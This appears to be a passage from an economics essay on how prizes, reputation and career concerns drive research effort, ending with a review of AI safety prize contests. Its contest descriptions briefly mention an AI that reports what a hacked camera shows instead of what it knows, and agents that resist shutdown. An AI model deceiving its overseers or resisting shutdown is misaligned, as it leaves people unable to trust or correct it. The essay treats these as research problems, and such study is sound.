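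When a winner shares the prize with a charity, her share of the cash raises effort only if it is worth more to her than the reputation she loses by taking it. Suppose the four researchers from the earlier example compete for $10,000 for one shared charity, and winning improves a researcher's reputation by an amount worth $1,500 to her. The effective prize is then $1,500, and each does $281 of work. If the winner also gets $500 to keep and her reputation gains just as much, effort rises to $375. But if taking the cash makes her look less generous and reduces the reputational gain to $800, the effective prize is $1,300 and effort falls to $244. Bénabou and Tirole's model gives a reason to expect some loss of reputation, but no experiment has measured it in a contest.

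Giving the whole prize to charity avoids that loss, though the winner has less to be proud of if the donation is compulsory. A winner who gives away $10,000 she could have kept shows that money matters little to her, which she can't show if she had no choice. But a winner who has the choice and keeps the money looks greedy, and some people may stay away to avoid the decision, as Schwartz and colleagues found when they gave residents the option to donate their recycling money.

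A reputation for skill may matter more than any of this. The Princeton students' low effort for the disliked charity showed that they had no interest in being known as fast typists. But researchers care about being seen as good at research, and winning a prize for the best paper is evidence that they are. Cash should do much less harm to this kind of reputation, because keeping the money doesn't make the paper any less clever.

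## How do career prospects change effort in a contest?

A reputation for skill helps a researcher get jobs and grants, so doing well in a contest can be worth more to her than the prize. She works harder now because her results shape what future employers and funders believe about her ability. Economists call this incentive career concerns. It enters the effective prize through r, and its size depends on how much people already know about her and on what the organiser publishes.

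### Working hard to look able

Bengt Holmström set out the standard model in 1982. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I*, give a version with two periods. In the first period, a worker's output is

y = ability + effort + luck.

Everyone can see a worker's output, but only she knows how hard she worked, and nobody, including her, knows her ability. Her wage is fixed in the first period, so working harder doesn't raise her pay in that period. In the second period, employers compete to hire her and pay her according to the ability they think she has.

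Suppose that ability and luck both follow normal distributions. Employers subtract the effort they expected from her output, and what remains is a mixture of ability and luck. For each unit by which output beats their expectations, they raise their estimate of her ability by

λ = ability variance / (ability variance + luck variance).

This λ has nothing to do with the one in Bénabou and Tirole's model. One more unit of effort raises output by one unit and next period's pay by λ. If effort e costs e²/2, the next unit costs e, so without discounting she chooses

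e = λ.

For a newcomer whose ability and luck both have a variance of 4, effort is 4/8, or 0.5. After several years of published work, the variance of her ability might fall to 1. Effort is then 1/5, or 0.2, because employers would attribute most of a good result to luck. A newcomer also has more years to benefit from a better reputation, which widens the difference.

Employers expect a newcomer to make an effort of 0.5 and allow for it when they judge her ability, so this effort doesn't mislead them. But if she did less, they would mistake the shortfall for a lack of ability, so she has to make the effort they expect. This incentive also depends on effort being hidden. If employers could see her hours, they would subtract the effort she actually made, and working harder would not improve her reputation. Visible effort can still improve a reputation for generosity, because it is evidence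 that she is generous.

### Publishing every score or only the winner

Contest organisers decide how much observers learn. TopCoder and Kaggle, which run programming and data-science contests, publish rankings of the people who compete, whereas many research prizes name only the winners. The following derivation, which is not a published result, applies Holmström's assumptions to a contest to see how much naming only the winners reduces effort.

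Suppose two researchers have equal reputations, neither knows her own ability, and observers know both entered. If the organiser publishes both scores, each researcher is in the same position as Holmström's worker and puts in effort λ. Her rival's score doesn't affect her reputation unless the same luck affected both of them.

If the organiser publishes only the winner's name, observers have much less to go on. Each score has a variance of s², which is the ability variance plus the luck variance. The higher of two such scores lies on average s/√π above the mean, and observers attribute a share λ of that to ability. They raise their estimate of the winner by λs/√π and lower their estimate of the loser by the same amount. The reputational gap between winning and losing is therefore

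2λs/√π.

The difference between the two scores has a variance of 2s². When both researchers work equally hard, a little more effort raises the chance of winning at a rate of

1/(2s√π)

per unit. Multiplying the gap by this rate gives the return on effort, which each researcher sets equal to the marginal cost, e:

e = λ/π ≈ 0.32λ.

A formula from Dewatripont and colleagues gives the same answer. They show that when ability is normally distributed, the return on effort equals the variance of people's reputations after the result divided by the variance of ability. In this contest, reputations rise or fall by λs/√π, so their variance is λ²s²/π. Dividing this by the variance of ability, λs², gives λ/π.

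| What observers learn | Effort, two newcomers | Effort, two better-known researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Who won and who lost | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Who won, but not who else entered | 0.08 | 0.03 |

In the last row, the loser looks like the many researchers who never entered, so her reputation barely changes. The gain from winning rather than losing is then half as large, and effort halves too.

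Adding contestants changes these results only moderately. If observers know who entered but learn only who won, effort falls from 0.35λ with four equal contestants to 0.26λ with ten.

Suppose that each unit of estimated ability adds $1,000 to a researcher's future income. When two newcomers compete, the winner's reputation then adds about $1,600 more than the loser's, close to the $1,500 used for r in the earlier examples. With two better-known researchers, the difference is only about $500.

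Cash, unlike career prospects, has a smaller effect on newcomers than on better-known researchers. Contestants who don't know their own ability in effect face more luck, so a fixed prize motivates them less. In this model, a prize worth one unit adds about 0.10 to each newcomer's effort and 0.13 to each better-known researcher's. A sponsor with little money but a lot of publicity to offer should therefore get more effort from newcomers.

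### When less information produces more effort

Publishing more about people's performance does not always make them work harder. In an example from Dewatripont and colleagues, students have an ability of 0, 1 or 5, each equally likely, and studying adds 1 to the grade. Suppose a student will study only if she expects to gain more than 0.5. If employers see the grades and expect nobody to study, she can gain only if her ability turns out to be 0, because studying then makes it look like 1. Her expected gain is one third, so she doesn't study.

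Now suppose employers see only whether her grade was at least 1. A pass is valuable because it puts a mediocre student in the same group as a brilliant one. When everyone studies, everyone passes, and employers value a pass at 2, the average ability. A student who stopped studying would fail one time in three and lose 2/3 on average, so she is now better off studying.

The example works because a few students are far better than the rest. Dewatripont and colleagues show that full grades produce more effort than pass or fail when the distributions of ability and luck are log-concave, a condition that holds for the normal distribution but rules out very long tails. If a few researchers are far more able than everyone else, naming only the winner could do better than the table suggests, because an ordinary winner might be mistaken for one of them. The three-to-one advantage for published scores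 assumes a normal distribution and may not hold for others.

An entrant works less hard if the organiser publishes her past record next to her result, because observers then rely less on the result. She works harder if the organiser publishes information about luck, such as how severe each judge was, because observers can correct for it and the score becomes better evidence of her ability.

### Who risks a reputation by entering

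A result can raise or lower a reputation. If observers' initial beliefs are unbiased, the possible gains and losses cancel out on average. In the contest between two newcomers where only the winner is named, the winner's estimated ability rises by 0.8 and the loser's falls by 0.8. Career concerns can't produce effort without this risk, because the return on effort is proportional to how much reputations vary after the result.

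On average, then, a newcomer in a contest with published scores puts in effort that costs her 0.125 and gains no reputation. If there were no prize, and each unit of reputation were worth the same to her as the last, she would do better to stay out. Career concerns make people work harder once they have entered, but don't necessarily lead them to enter.

Career prospects attract people to the contest who think that observers underrate them. A newcomer whose ability is 2 units higher than people believe can expect a public score to raise her reputation by λ × 2, or 1 unit. Someone whom people overrate by 2 units can expect to lose 1 unit, so an established researcher who suspects she has been lucky so far has good reason to avoid the contest. But people are often wrong about their own ability, so the contest also attracts overconfident people who mistakenly think they are underrated.

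Observers may also draw conclusions from the decision to enter. *Self-Employment as a Signal* (2025) models workers who choose between self-employment, where the public can see their performance, and jobs where it can't. A cutoff in talent determines who becomes self-employed, and sophisticated employers infer something about workers' talent from the fact that they applied. If observers know that able researchers enter a prize contest, they could begin to see staying out as a sign of weakness. That seems unlikely for a new prize that most researchers ignore, but it could happen with a famous one.

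Entry also depends on whether a gain in reputation would help a researcher more than a loss would hurt her. Suppose observers give a well-known researcher an 80% chance of winning. Their opinion of her after the contest must, on average, equal their opinion before it, so losing must lower her reputation four times as much as winning raises it. That alone need not keep her out, because she is also four times as likely to win as to lose. But she will stay out if her position depends on remaining near the top, so that one large drop hurts her more than four small gains help her.

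A newcomer, by contrast, may have good reason to compete. Suppose a fellowship accepts only people whose estimated ability is at least 0.5 above average, and observers think she is average. She has no chance of getting in if she stays out of the contest, but if she beats one other newcomer, her estimated ability rises by 0.8 and she gets in. Losing leaves her no worse off, because she would not have got in anyway.

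However, newcomers who already have a job can be more cautious than their experienced colleagues. *What Makes Geeks Tick?* (Xu, Nian and Cabral, 2014), a study of programmers, cites research by Chevalier and Ellison on mutual fund managers. In that research, keeping a job depended more on performance for younger managers than for older ones, which gave the younger managers a reason to avoid unusual bets.

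People who need a very good result may also choose riskier projects. Suppose a newcomer must raise observers' estimate of her ability by 2 units to get a job, and the organiser publishes scores. An ordinary project gives her about an 8% chance. If she secretly picks a project with three times the luck variance, observers still attribute half of any unexpected part of her score to ability, and her chance doubles to 16%. If they know how risky the project is, they attribute only a quarter to ability, and her chance falls to about 2%. Risky entries should therefore be a problem mainly when observers can't tell how much a result depended on luck.

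An organiser who wants established researchers to enter could keep the losers' names secret. This halves the career incentive when there are two contestants and reduces it by a quarter when there are four, but it removes most of the risk of entering. Secrecy looks worthwhile for established researchers, since their career incentive was small to begin with.

### Status as a prize

Some people want to rank above their colleagues whether or not it helps their careers. *Contests for Status* (Moldovanu, Sela and Shi, 2007) models a contest in which the organiser sorts contestants into classes by performance. Each contestant's status equals the number of people in lower classes minus the number in higher ones. Total status is always zero, because nobody can gain status without somebody else losing it.

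If the organiser ranks four researchers from first to last, their status is 3, 1, −1 and −3. If the organiser names only the winner, her status is 3 and everyone else's is −1. In this model, contestants know their own ability, and more able contestants find effort easier. Moldovanu and colleagues show that the top class should always contain just one person. Whether to divide up the rest depends on how ability is distributed. A full ranking is best when abilities have an increasing hazard rate, as they do in the normal and uniform distributions. When outstanding talent is rare enough, it is best to name only the winner.

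With four contestants and abilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, total effort in the model's equilibrium is 4 when the organiser announces the full ranking and 2.4 when the organiser names only the winner. The most able contestants work equally hard in both cases, but a contestant with ability 0.5 puts in only a quarter as much effort when only the winner is named. Similarly, the weaker contestants in Freeman and Gelber's maze experiment reduced their effort once they knew how they compared with the others.

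Two classes can still be a reasonable choice if a full ranking is costly or unpleasant. When the hazard rate is increasing, the best division into two classes produces at least half as much effort as a full ranking. Adding contestants also increases total effort, as long as the organiser adds the extra places to the lowest class.

Unlike career concerns, the desire for status doesn't depend on observers being unsure about anyone's ability. A researcher whose ability nobody doubts has almost nothing to gain for her career from winning, but she may still want to come first. Moldovanu and colleagues assume that people care about rank, so their results are about how to use the desire for status and don't measure how strong it is.

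They also find that when status comes entirely from prize money, the best design has two classes, with a single winner in the top one. A donated prize doesn't make the winner richer, so any status has to come from the title or the ranking.

### Programmers who are looking for a job

Most of the field evidence on career concerns in work for the public comes from programmers. Volunteers write a good deal of open-source software, which anyone can use for free. Lerner and Tirole proposed in 2002 that some of these volunteers do it to impress employers. As Xu and colleagues summarize it, this incentive is stronger when more people can see the performance, when effort affects the performance more, and when the performance is better evidence of talent. Lerner and Tirole also noted that career concerns are hard to distinguish from the pleasure of being recognized by peers, which they called ego gratification.

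Xu and colleagues tried to separate the two by looking at what happens when someone gets a new job. They studied Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Other users' votes on the answers add to the author's public reputation score. A related site let employers pay to search the CVs of selected contributors and see their Stack Overflow records.

A person who has just changed jobs has less need to impress employers, but she may also have less free time. To allow for this, the study compared answers with edits to other people's posts, which also take time but, according to the study, earn no reputation points. The sample was active users in the United States who changed jobs with a gap of no more than a month.

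The published version of *What Makes Geeks Tick?* reports that after users started a new job, the activity that earned them reputation fell by 23.7% and their other activity fell by 7.4%. If the second figure reflects the loss of free time, the remaining 16 percentage points are the career effect. Ego gratification should not have fallen nearly as much, because a good answer earns its writer as many votes after a job change as before.

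The comparison assumes that everything else that changes with a new job affects edits and answers equally. But new colleagues might satisfy a wish to help or to show off, which would probably reduce answers more than edits. The published version reports evidence against several other explanations, including that people have only short stretches of free time, or that their new work no longer matches the questions. The people in the sample had put their CVs on a recruitment site, so they probably cared about employers more than the average contributor did. On the other hand, they might want another job later, so taking a job would not have removed their career concerns altogether.

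In *Career Concerns As Public Good*, Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck (2024) looked for the same effect before a job change. They followed 22,896 users of GitHub, the largest platform for sharing code, who moved to another city between 2015 and 2021. About a third changed employer at the same time. The others served as a comparison group, since they also faced the disruption of moving but had no new employer to impress. The researchers counted contributions to projects that a user worked on alone, which an employer can easily credit to one person.

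In the 15 months before changing jobs, open-source developers contributed about 12% more than the comparison group, relative to the earlier difference between the two groups. After the move, they contributed about 8% less. These percentages are approximate because many users contribute nothing in a typical month, and the results depend on how the analysis treats those zeros. Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck calculate that job changes account for about 5% of all open-source activity, assuming that developers change jobs every three years and respond each time as these movers did.

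Activity was highest 10 to 14 months before the recorded move, up to a quarter above the comparison group, and then declined. Users could have been preparing for a job search, especially as they often recorded their moves late or early and the data captured their locations only about every six months. But a year is a long time to prepare, and some may have been bored or underemployed in a job they already meant to leave.

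### Do people with less to prove respond less?

In Holmström's model, career prospects motivate people less once their reputation is well established, but the GitHub evidence is mixed. Users who moved to one of the five largest American technology companies showed no significant increase in activity before the move. Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck suggest that such people already have excellent credentials, though these companies may also care less about open-source work. People who moved to another country increased their activity about 55% more than those who moved within a country, perhaps because foreign employers find their degrees harder to judge.

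But users with many followers on GitHub increased their activity about as much as users with few. Followers are the most direct sign in these data that other programmers know someone's work, so this result is hard to reconcile with the model. Perhaps the followers are other programmers, and the people who make hiring decisions have never heard of a user with many followers.

Research on other labour markets fits the prediction better. Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck describe a study by Pallais in which detailed public performance records helped workers on an online job platform find work later, especially those with little experience. They also mention a study of football by Miklós-Thal and Ullrich, which found career concerns among players whose prospects were uncertain. Football is a contest, unlike most of the work in these studies, but it is harder to tell what a player contributed to a team's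 result than which paper a researcher wrote.

An election gives a more direct estimate of how much a public win helps a career. In *Estimating Career Benefits from Online Community Leadership*, Forderer and Burtch followed IT professionals who ran for election as moderators of Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow. Between 2010 and 2020, winning raised the probability of changing jobs over the next two years by 4.7 to 12.3 percentage points, depending on the method, and there were signs that it also raised salaries.

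One of the two methods, a regression discontinuity design, compares candidates who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost. These candidates should be about equally able, so the difference is unlikely to arise only because better people win. But the winners then worked as moderators, and the experience or contacts may have helped them more than the title. A research prize normally doesn't come with a job to do afterwards, so its effect on a career could well be smaller. The study also measures only the reward for winning, not how hard the candidates worked to get it.

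### Career motives, learning and enjoyment

Most surveys of open-source contributors reviewed by Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck find a mixture of motives, in which enjoyment, shared values and learning matter more than pay or job prospects. Novices are more likely than others to mention learning and careers. People may understate motives that sound selfish, so it is useful to look at what they do as well. But a 12% increase in activity before a job change is compatible with the surveys, because it leaves most of the activity unexplained by career motives.

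Learning is the hardest motive to rule out. The GitHub users increased their work most in web development and data engineering, and the increase was about twice as large in the best-paid programming languages as in other languages on the same pay list. People trying to impress employers would do this, but so would people practising for a new job who don't care who sees their work. Most of the additional work also went into projects that other users had not bookmarked or copied, as one would expect of both practice exercises and showpieces.

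A sponsor should get more effort from publicity if people want to show their skill, but not if they only want to learn. The Stack Overflow comparison is better evidence for separating these motives, because writing answers earns public credit and editing doesn't. But writing answers probably also teaches people more than editing does, so learning may explain part of the difference.

The unpopular projects also suggest a drawback of relying on career concerns. People choose work that makes them look good to employers, which may not be the work that others need. But Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck note that many of the projects were websites, which other programmers have little reason to copy, so the number of copies may understate their value. In a research contest, judges can steer people toward useful work by rewarding it, as long as future employers take the judges' decisions into account.

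Pay is easier to separate, since most of the work in these studies was unpaid. Money might weaken the other motives, and Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck cite one study of open-source developers in which it did. They also cite two studies in which sponsorship had a positive overall effect on developers' activity. This suggests that public work done partly to build a reputation for skill can continue when people are paid, unlike the Princeton students' extra effort in front of an audience, which disappeared when they were paid.

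All the data on programmers come from 2021 or earlier, before AI systems could write much of a programmer's code. Recruiters surveyed by Marlow and Dabbish considered GitHub activity a better sign of technical ability and motivation than a CV. They may trust it less now that a weak programmer can publish good code written by AI. In Holmström's model, anything that makes output poorer evidence of ability lowers λ, which gives people less reason to work hard for their reputation. The same would apply to a prize for research papers if judges and employers could no longer tell how much of a paper was the researcher's own work.

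## What have prizes for AI safety research attracted?

AI safety researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend and to stop them from causing serious harm. Much of their work is on alignment, the problem of building systems whose goals match human ones. The field is small and has few agreed methods, so the best idea on a problem could come from someone no funder has heard of. A prize lets a funder pay for that idea without guessing who will have it. Some funders also hope that prizes will make the field more prestigious.

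The organisers of four contests between 2017 and 2023 published how many entries they received and what they paid. The results show how researchers respond to cash and credit together, but not how they respond to a donated prize, because winners could keep the money.

| Contest | Entries | Prizes | Money paid | Money per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, round 1 (2017) | 40 | 6 | $15,000 | $375 |
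| Round 2 (early 2018) | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| Round 3 (mid-2018) | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| Round 4 (late 2018) | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge (2022) | 197 | 32 | $274,000 | $1,391 |
| AI Alignment Awards (2023) | 118 | 7 | $66,000 | $559 |
| AI Worldviews Contest (2023) | 135 | 6 | $225,000 | $1,667 |

*The money for the 2022 contest includes 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, and the money for the AI Alignment Awards includes five.*

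The AI Alignment Prize accepted technical, philosophical and strategic ideas about alignment, in blog posts as well as papers. Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev ran it, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, funded it. Its four rounds paid a total of $60,000, although some summaries give $50,000.

In 2022, Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), held a contest on one problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). For example, a thief might steal a diamond guarded by an AI and hack the camera so that the diamond still seems to be there. The AI may know that the diamond is gone, but if people reward it for answers that look right to them, it could learn to describe what the camera shows. ARC asked for training methods that would make the AI report what it knows.

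The AI Alignment Awards set two problems. The first was that a system trained towards one goal may learn a different goal that was correlated with it during training. The second was how to build a capable agent that neither resists being shut down nor tries to cause its own shutdown. Richard Ngo, Lauro Langosco, Nate Soares and John Wentworth, who had all worked on such questions, judged the entries.

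Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, used its AI Worldviews Contest to look for arguments that could change its views on when AI might become powerful enough to transform society and how likely that was to end in catastrophe. A panel of judges awarded two prizes of $50,000, two of $37,500 and two of $25,000.

### Why entries to the AI Alignment Prize fell

The first round of the AI alignment prize went so well that the organisers tripled the $5,000 they had planned to pay, as Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano reported in *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round* (2018). They closed the prize a year later, after entries had fallen by three-quarters even though the money paid per entry had risen fivefold.

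Part of the fall may come from differences in counting and entry rules. Some people submitted several pieces in the second round, the figure for the third round is the number of participants, and the fourth round allowed only one entry each. But the organisers kept the fourth round open for five and a half months, because they thought two and a half might have been too short (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2018), and still received only ten entries.

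One organiser thought novelty had attracted people at first, but that the prize offered too little money and prestige to keep them. In his view, nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000, and ten times the money would mostly attract bad entries. Prestige was the stronger incentive, but it fell as the number of entries fell, which further reduced entries in the next round.

The lottery model from the first section gives a reason to doubt that falling prestige was the main cause. A contestant gains P/n² by entering, so a fall from 40 contestants to 10 makes entry 16 times as attractive if the effective prize, P, stays the same. The top cash prize rose from $5,000 to $7,500. Even if all the prestige had vanished, entry would have become less attractive only if prestige had originally been worth at least 15 times the cash. When the prize closed, a reader argued more simply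 that entries ought to settle at some level because fewer rivals meant a better chance of winning.

That model assumes equally able contestants, but these differed in ability. Three people, Scott Garrabrant, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Turner, won eight of the 17 prizes, worth $38,000 of the $60,000, though Garrabrant shared one with a co-author. Potential entrants could see this from the lists of winners. One entrant guessed that about 30 people had tried early on and then given up because the winning entries looked more polished than anything they could write. People in Freeman and Gelber's maze experiment reacted similarly once they knew they were near the bottom. This explanation seems more convincing to me than a spiral of falling prestige, but it rests on a few comments and a list of winners.

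The organisers' time was also scarce. They read every entry and emailed feedback to many entrants. After closing the prize, one of them said that it was still a good use of money and that it mainly required time. He had suggested stopping because working on a project that wasn't growing was no fun. Mowshowitz promised to write up the lessons, but a reader who later looked for the write-up couldn't find it.

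### Whose recognition counts

Some winners cared more about recognition than about money. Tom Everitt, who shared first prize in the second round, said so when he thanked the organisers. One organiser refused a reader's request for a list of all the first-round entries, because much of the prize's value came from drawing attention only to the winners.

Recognition helps a researcher's career only if it comes from people her colleagues respect. Before the AI Alignment Awards closed, a machine-learning researcher complained that the four judges seemed to have only one first-author paper at a leading conference between them. He guessed that most people in his laboratory would take the contest as a sign that rich people who knew nothing about machine learning were behind the worry about AI. The organisers replied that they had picked judges who had thought hard about the contest's two problems,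 and that the contest was not mainly for established researchers. That is a fair defence of the judging, but it doesn't answer the point about prestige. The r in the effective prize would be small for a machine-learning researcher whose colleagues had never heard of the judges.

A larger prize may not solve this. In 2022, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, investigated very large alignment prizes and found only a weak link between the size of a prize and its prestige. It also reported that participation in earlier contests run by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, depended heavily on whether the topic belonged to mainstream research. The investigation took about 16 hours, and its author called it very preliminary.

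### Paying everyone who clears a bar

The ELK contest received almost 20 times as many entries as the last round of the AI Alignment Prize. It offered more money, but it also chose winners differently. According to *ELK prize results*, by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the judges gave a prize to any proposal they thought overcame all the counterexamples ARC had listed so far. The number of winners was not fixed, so the contest was closer to a bounty than to a rank-order tournament, and a strong entry did not reduce anyone else's chance of winning. More than a quarter of the proposals earned a prize or an honourable mention.

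ARC also paid some people early. Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* announced $70,000 for the best of the 30 proposals received by mid-January, a month before the deadline. The other 167 came later. The early payments may have persuaded people that ARC would pay and that they could win, although people often wait until the deadline to submit.

Career prospects probably mattered too. The forum post *Consider trying the ELK contest* described the contest as mostly a way for ARC to find researchers to hire, so entrants had a chance to impress a possible employer. ARC did not publish all the submissions, and it warned that failing to win a prize was not a consistent sign of a proposal's value, so losing did little harm to an entrant's reputation. The contest differed from the AI Alignment Prize in its money, rules, problem and chance of a job, so we can't tell from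 the entry counts which of these attracted people.

### Rewarding work that was already under way

In the second round of the AI Alignment Prize, Everitt and Marcus Hutter won $5,000 for a 67-page paper. A reader commenting on Mowshowitz and Slepnev's *Announcement AI alignment prize round 2 winners and next* (2018) asked why a prize meant to stimulate new work should go to a paper already in progress.

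Someone who appears to be Christiano defended the award in a reply. He said that he wanted good alignment researchers to have plenty of money, and that refusing to pay for work already under way would just leave the money with him. Such a rule would also push every winner to make it look as though the prize had made a difference, making it very hard to tell when it had. Another reader pointed out that the prize could raise the prestige of useful research even if it hadn't caused the winning work, as long as people trusted the judges to reward usefulness. A critic accepted that a general rule would have odd side effects, but thought any reasonable cutoff would clearly exclude this paper.

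By the time the prize closed, the complaint had come to cover incentives as well as value for money. One reader said that entering no longer seemed worthwhile, because most winners had some standing in the field and would have done the work anyway. A prize that keeps going to established researchers gives newcomers little reason to try.

The winners' accounts are more favourable to the prize. Garrabrant, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said his first winning post had been 20% written for months and he would probably not have finished it without the prize. Writing it also got him into the habit of publishing. Kosoy said that without the prize she would probably not have written her third-round winner, or would have written it much later, because she was usually reluctant to publish anything without a substantial theorem. Turner, a student who worked on alignment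 in his spare time, had instead developed his first winning idea for an application to a research centre.

The two established researchers gave the prize more credit than the newcomer did. Winners have some reason to be generous about a prize they have just received, but these accounts are specific enough to take seriously. They suggest that the prize led people to write up existing ideas more than to start new lines of research. That may be worth paying for, since other people can't use an idea that stays in a drafts folder.

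Some readers also thought that a year was too short a trial. If a few people produce most of the valuable research, the same people are likely to win at first, until promising newcomers realise that the money will keep coming and spend the time to catch up. One reader argued that sponsors should commit to offering prizes for a substantial period, so that people could start on ideas that take six months to develop. He admitted that this would require a lot of trust as well as money.

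The AI Alignment Prize did not test that proposal, because it ran for only 14 months and the organisers announced one round at a time. Turner's record fits the argument, since he won second prize in the third round and a first prize in the fourth. Closing the prize also disappointed people who had planned ahead. One had missed the last deadline and was preparing an entry for the next round, and another had hoped a prize would give him a reason to write up work from his doctorate. But the number of entries fell throughout the year, so there was little sign that more newcomers were preparing to compete.

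Open Philanthropy later paid openly for finished work. Alongside the Worldviews prizes, it gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament on existential risk that had ended five months before the contest opened. The award could only encourage similar work in future, by showing researchers that they might be paid for a good challenge to the funder's views even if nobody had asked for it.

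### What the judges received

The number and quality of the ELK proposals surprised ARC's judges, and several proposals contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to them. But most explored approaches that ARC had already considered, and a few families of ideas covered about 90% of the submissions. When many people work separately on the same problem, a sponsor may pay several times for nearly the same idea.

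One winning idea was that developers could penalise an AI whose answers jump when the world has barely changed. Suppose a thief puts a screen in front of a camera that is filming a diamond. The screen shows a film of the diamond, and the thief puts it up faster on each attempt. On the tenth attempt, it goes up between two frames, so a viewer notices nothing. An AI that reports what happened will give similar answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, but one that reports what a viewer would believe will suddenly change its answer.

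ARC objected that a small change inside the AI may stand for a large change in the world. If the AI stores facts as sentences, for example, adding "not" to one changes little of what is stored but reverses its meaning. The idea had handled every earlier counterexample, which was enough for a prize, but it did not solve the problem.

The AI Alignment Awards also rewarded promise. *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* (Orpheus16 and Olive Branch, 2023) includes the judges' comments. Wentworth wrote that one $11,000 winner's proposal "itself isn't particularly promising", but that its author understood part of the problem unusually well. Soares was more enthusiastic about the winning entries on shutdown. Elliott Thornley received $16,000, the largest prize, for proving that useful agents will tend to resist or seek shutdown unless they break at least one of a list of conditions,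 and for suggesting which condition to give up. Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for a short proof that such an agent can't have two desirable properties at once. Soares expected the proof to be useful for checking other proposals.

Open Philanthropy's judges did not endorse everything in the entries they chose, and said that a different panel could reasonably have picked other winners. The contest's purpose was to change their minds, but they did not say whether any entry had. A commenter on Open Philanthropy's announcement asked about this, and suggested that it would be just as useful to know if the contest had been a disappointment.

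Luck in judging weakens the incentive to work harder, as the tournament model in the first section shows. Rethink Priorities therefore favoured prizes for engineering problems, where judges can see whether a solution works, over large prizes for theory or philosophy. It doubted that outsiders would put much effort into a problem if success meant five alignment researchers liked the answer.

Some newer contests reward work that is easier to test. The Center for AI Safety's SafeBench competition offered $250,000 for benchmarks, which are standard tests of how safe an AI system is, and gave three of the winners $50,000 each. An OpenAI contest for finding flaws in its models attracted more than 600 submissions, according to Durner, who took part. In the neighbouring field of computer security, Foresight Institute's *Secure AI* page lists a $10,000 prize for making secure systems easy to use,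 with a deadline in July 2026. Public funders also use grants, which pay researchers before the results are in. The British government's AI Security Institute has supported alignment projects this way.

### Giving up the credit or the money

In September 2022, the prize platform Superlinear launched the Truman Prize for effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. *The $100,000 Truman Prize* offered $5,000 to $10,000 to people who had declined credit because their work would do more good that way. One example was a researcher who lets a politician present her idea as his own so that more people accept it. The $100,000 in the title was the whole fund, and some readers found the title misleading.

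Anyone who knew about such a case could nominate the person responsible. A member of an eight-person committee would then choose two other people to help verify the story and decide on an award. The names of those three would always be public, but they could withhold the winner's name, the work or both. They might announce an award at once and name the winner five years later.

The prize removes less of the reputational reward than it seems to. If the committee names the winner without describing her work, the public learns that she did something valuable and didn't insist on the credit, which is good for her image. One supporter said that the amount was mostly about recognition, and that government employees could still be recognized if the law stopped them from accepting the money.

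One critic doubted that many people would have kept a brilliant idea to themselves without the chance of winning $5,000 to $10,000. The reply was that the prize would encourage a norm, leading people who had never thought of giving up credit to perhaps consider it. Another critic objected that the prize rewarded secrecy, such as an organisation hiding its links with somebody the public would distrust. A defender answered that the judges would not reward people for hiding bad behaviour. Neither the announcement nor the discussion below it mentions an award, so it is unclear whether the prize changed anyone's behaviour.

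A few people in the alignment contests gave up credit or money. One ELK winner, known only as P, took $10,000 but asked to remain anonymous. Another, who had won an earlier prize from ARC, asked it to give a quarter of his money to Scott Viteri. He explained in a comment on *ELK First Round Contest Winners* that he would have been about half as likely to have his idea without reading something Viteri had written. He therefore attributed half of the idea's expected value to both of them and split that half equally. In the AI Alignment Awards, Ethan Perez's team won $6,000, but the organisers divided it among his three colleagues because he had advised the project.

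These cases show that credit and money can go to different people without much difficulty. They are weak evidence about effort, because the organisers' rules determined Perez's share and the quarter for Viteri was decided after the work was done. Someone who gives away part of a prize she has already won might have worked less hard if she had known from the start that she would have to.

### How much work an entry represents

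The number of entries doesn't measure how much work went into them, and few entrants have said how long they spent. Holden Karnofsky, who had little technical training but had talked a great deal with Christiano about AI, spent 20 to 30 hours on his ELK proposals. ARC would have paid him $15,000, or at least $500 an hour, if he had not been on its board. Turner thought about his first winning idea for five to ten hours a week over a few months, but spent only about 13 hours on the second, including five making it look nice. Another person did not enter the AI Alignment Prize because he thought a winning entry would take him about a month.

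Entry counts also leave out people who started and gave up. GoodAI's *$15,000 of prizes for Solving the AI Race finalists* reports that 194 people or teams registered for a contest on how to avoid a dangerous race to build AI, but only 59 entries arrived. Some of the others may have done useful reading or thinking, though some may have done nothing after registering.

One rough estimate for a different essay contest assumed that each entry took 27 hours to write, with a plausible range of 15 to 50, and 1.4 hours to judge. At those rates, the ELK proposals would have taken about 5,300 hours to write, and ARC paid about $52 an hour for them. The AI Alignment Awards entries would have taken about 3,200 hours, at $21 an hour. Judging the ELK proposals would have taken nearly seven weeks of full-time work, which is a lot for an organisation that then had two researchers.

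Rethink Priorities made a similar calculation for a much larger prize. It guessed that the seven Millennium Prizes in mathematics had attracted seven million hours of research over about 20 years, and that a very large alignment prize might attract a fortieth of that, or 175,000 hours. If $100 million were enough, each hour would cost about $570, roughly 11 times the estimate for ELK. The author later thought existing AI prizes would have been a better basis for the guess than the Millennium Prizes, which are far more prestigious among academics.

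Some of the hours spent on prize entries come from people who would otherwise have done other safety research, so a low cost per hour doesn't necessarily make a prize good value. A colleague of the author at Rethink Priorities argued that a prize would need to attract many people from outside the field to have much effect, and that those who care most about the money may not be the best researchers. The published results don't show how many entrants were new to alignment, or how many stayed. One entrant in the AI Alignment Awards who won nothing said the contest was worthwhile because it forced him to read more about the problem. The winners' lists don't show how common that was, but a follow-up survey of all entrants would be an inexpensive way to find out.

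## What moves effort in bounties for security flaws and AI failures?

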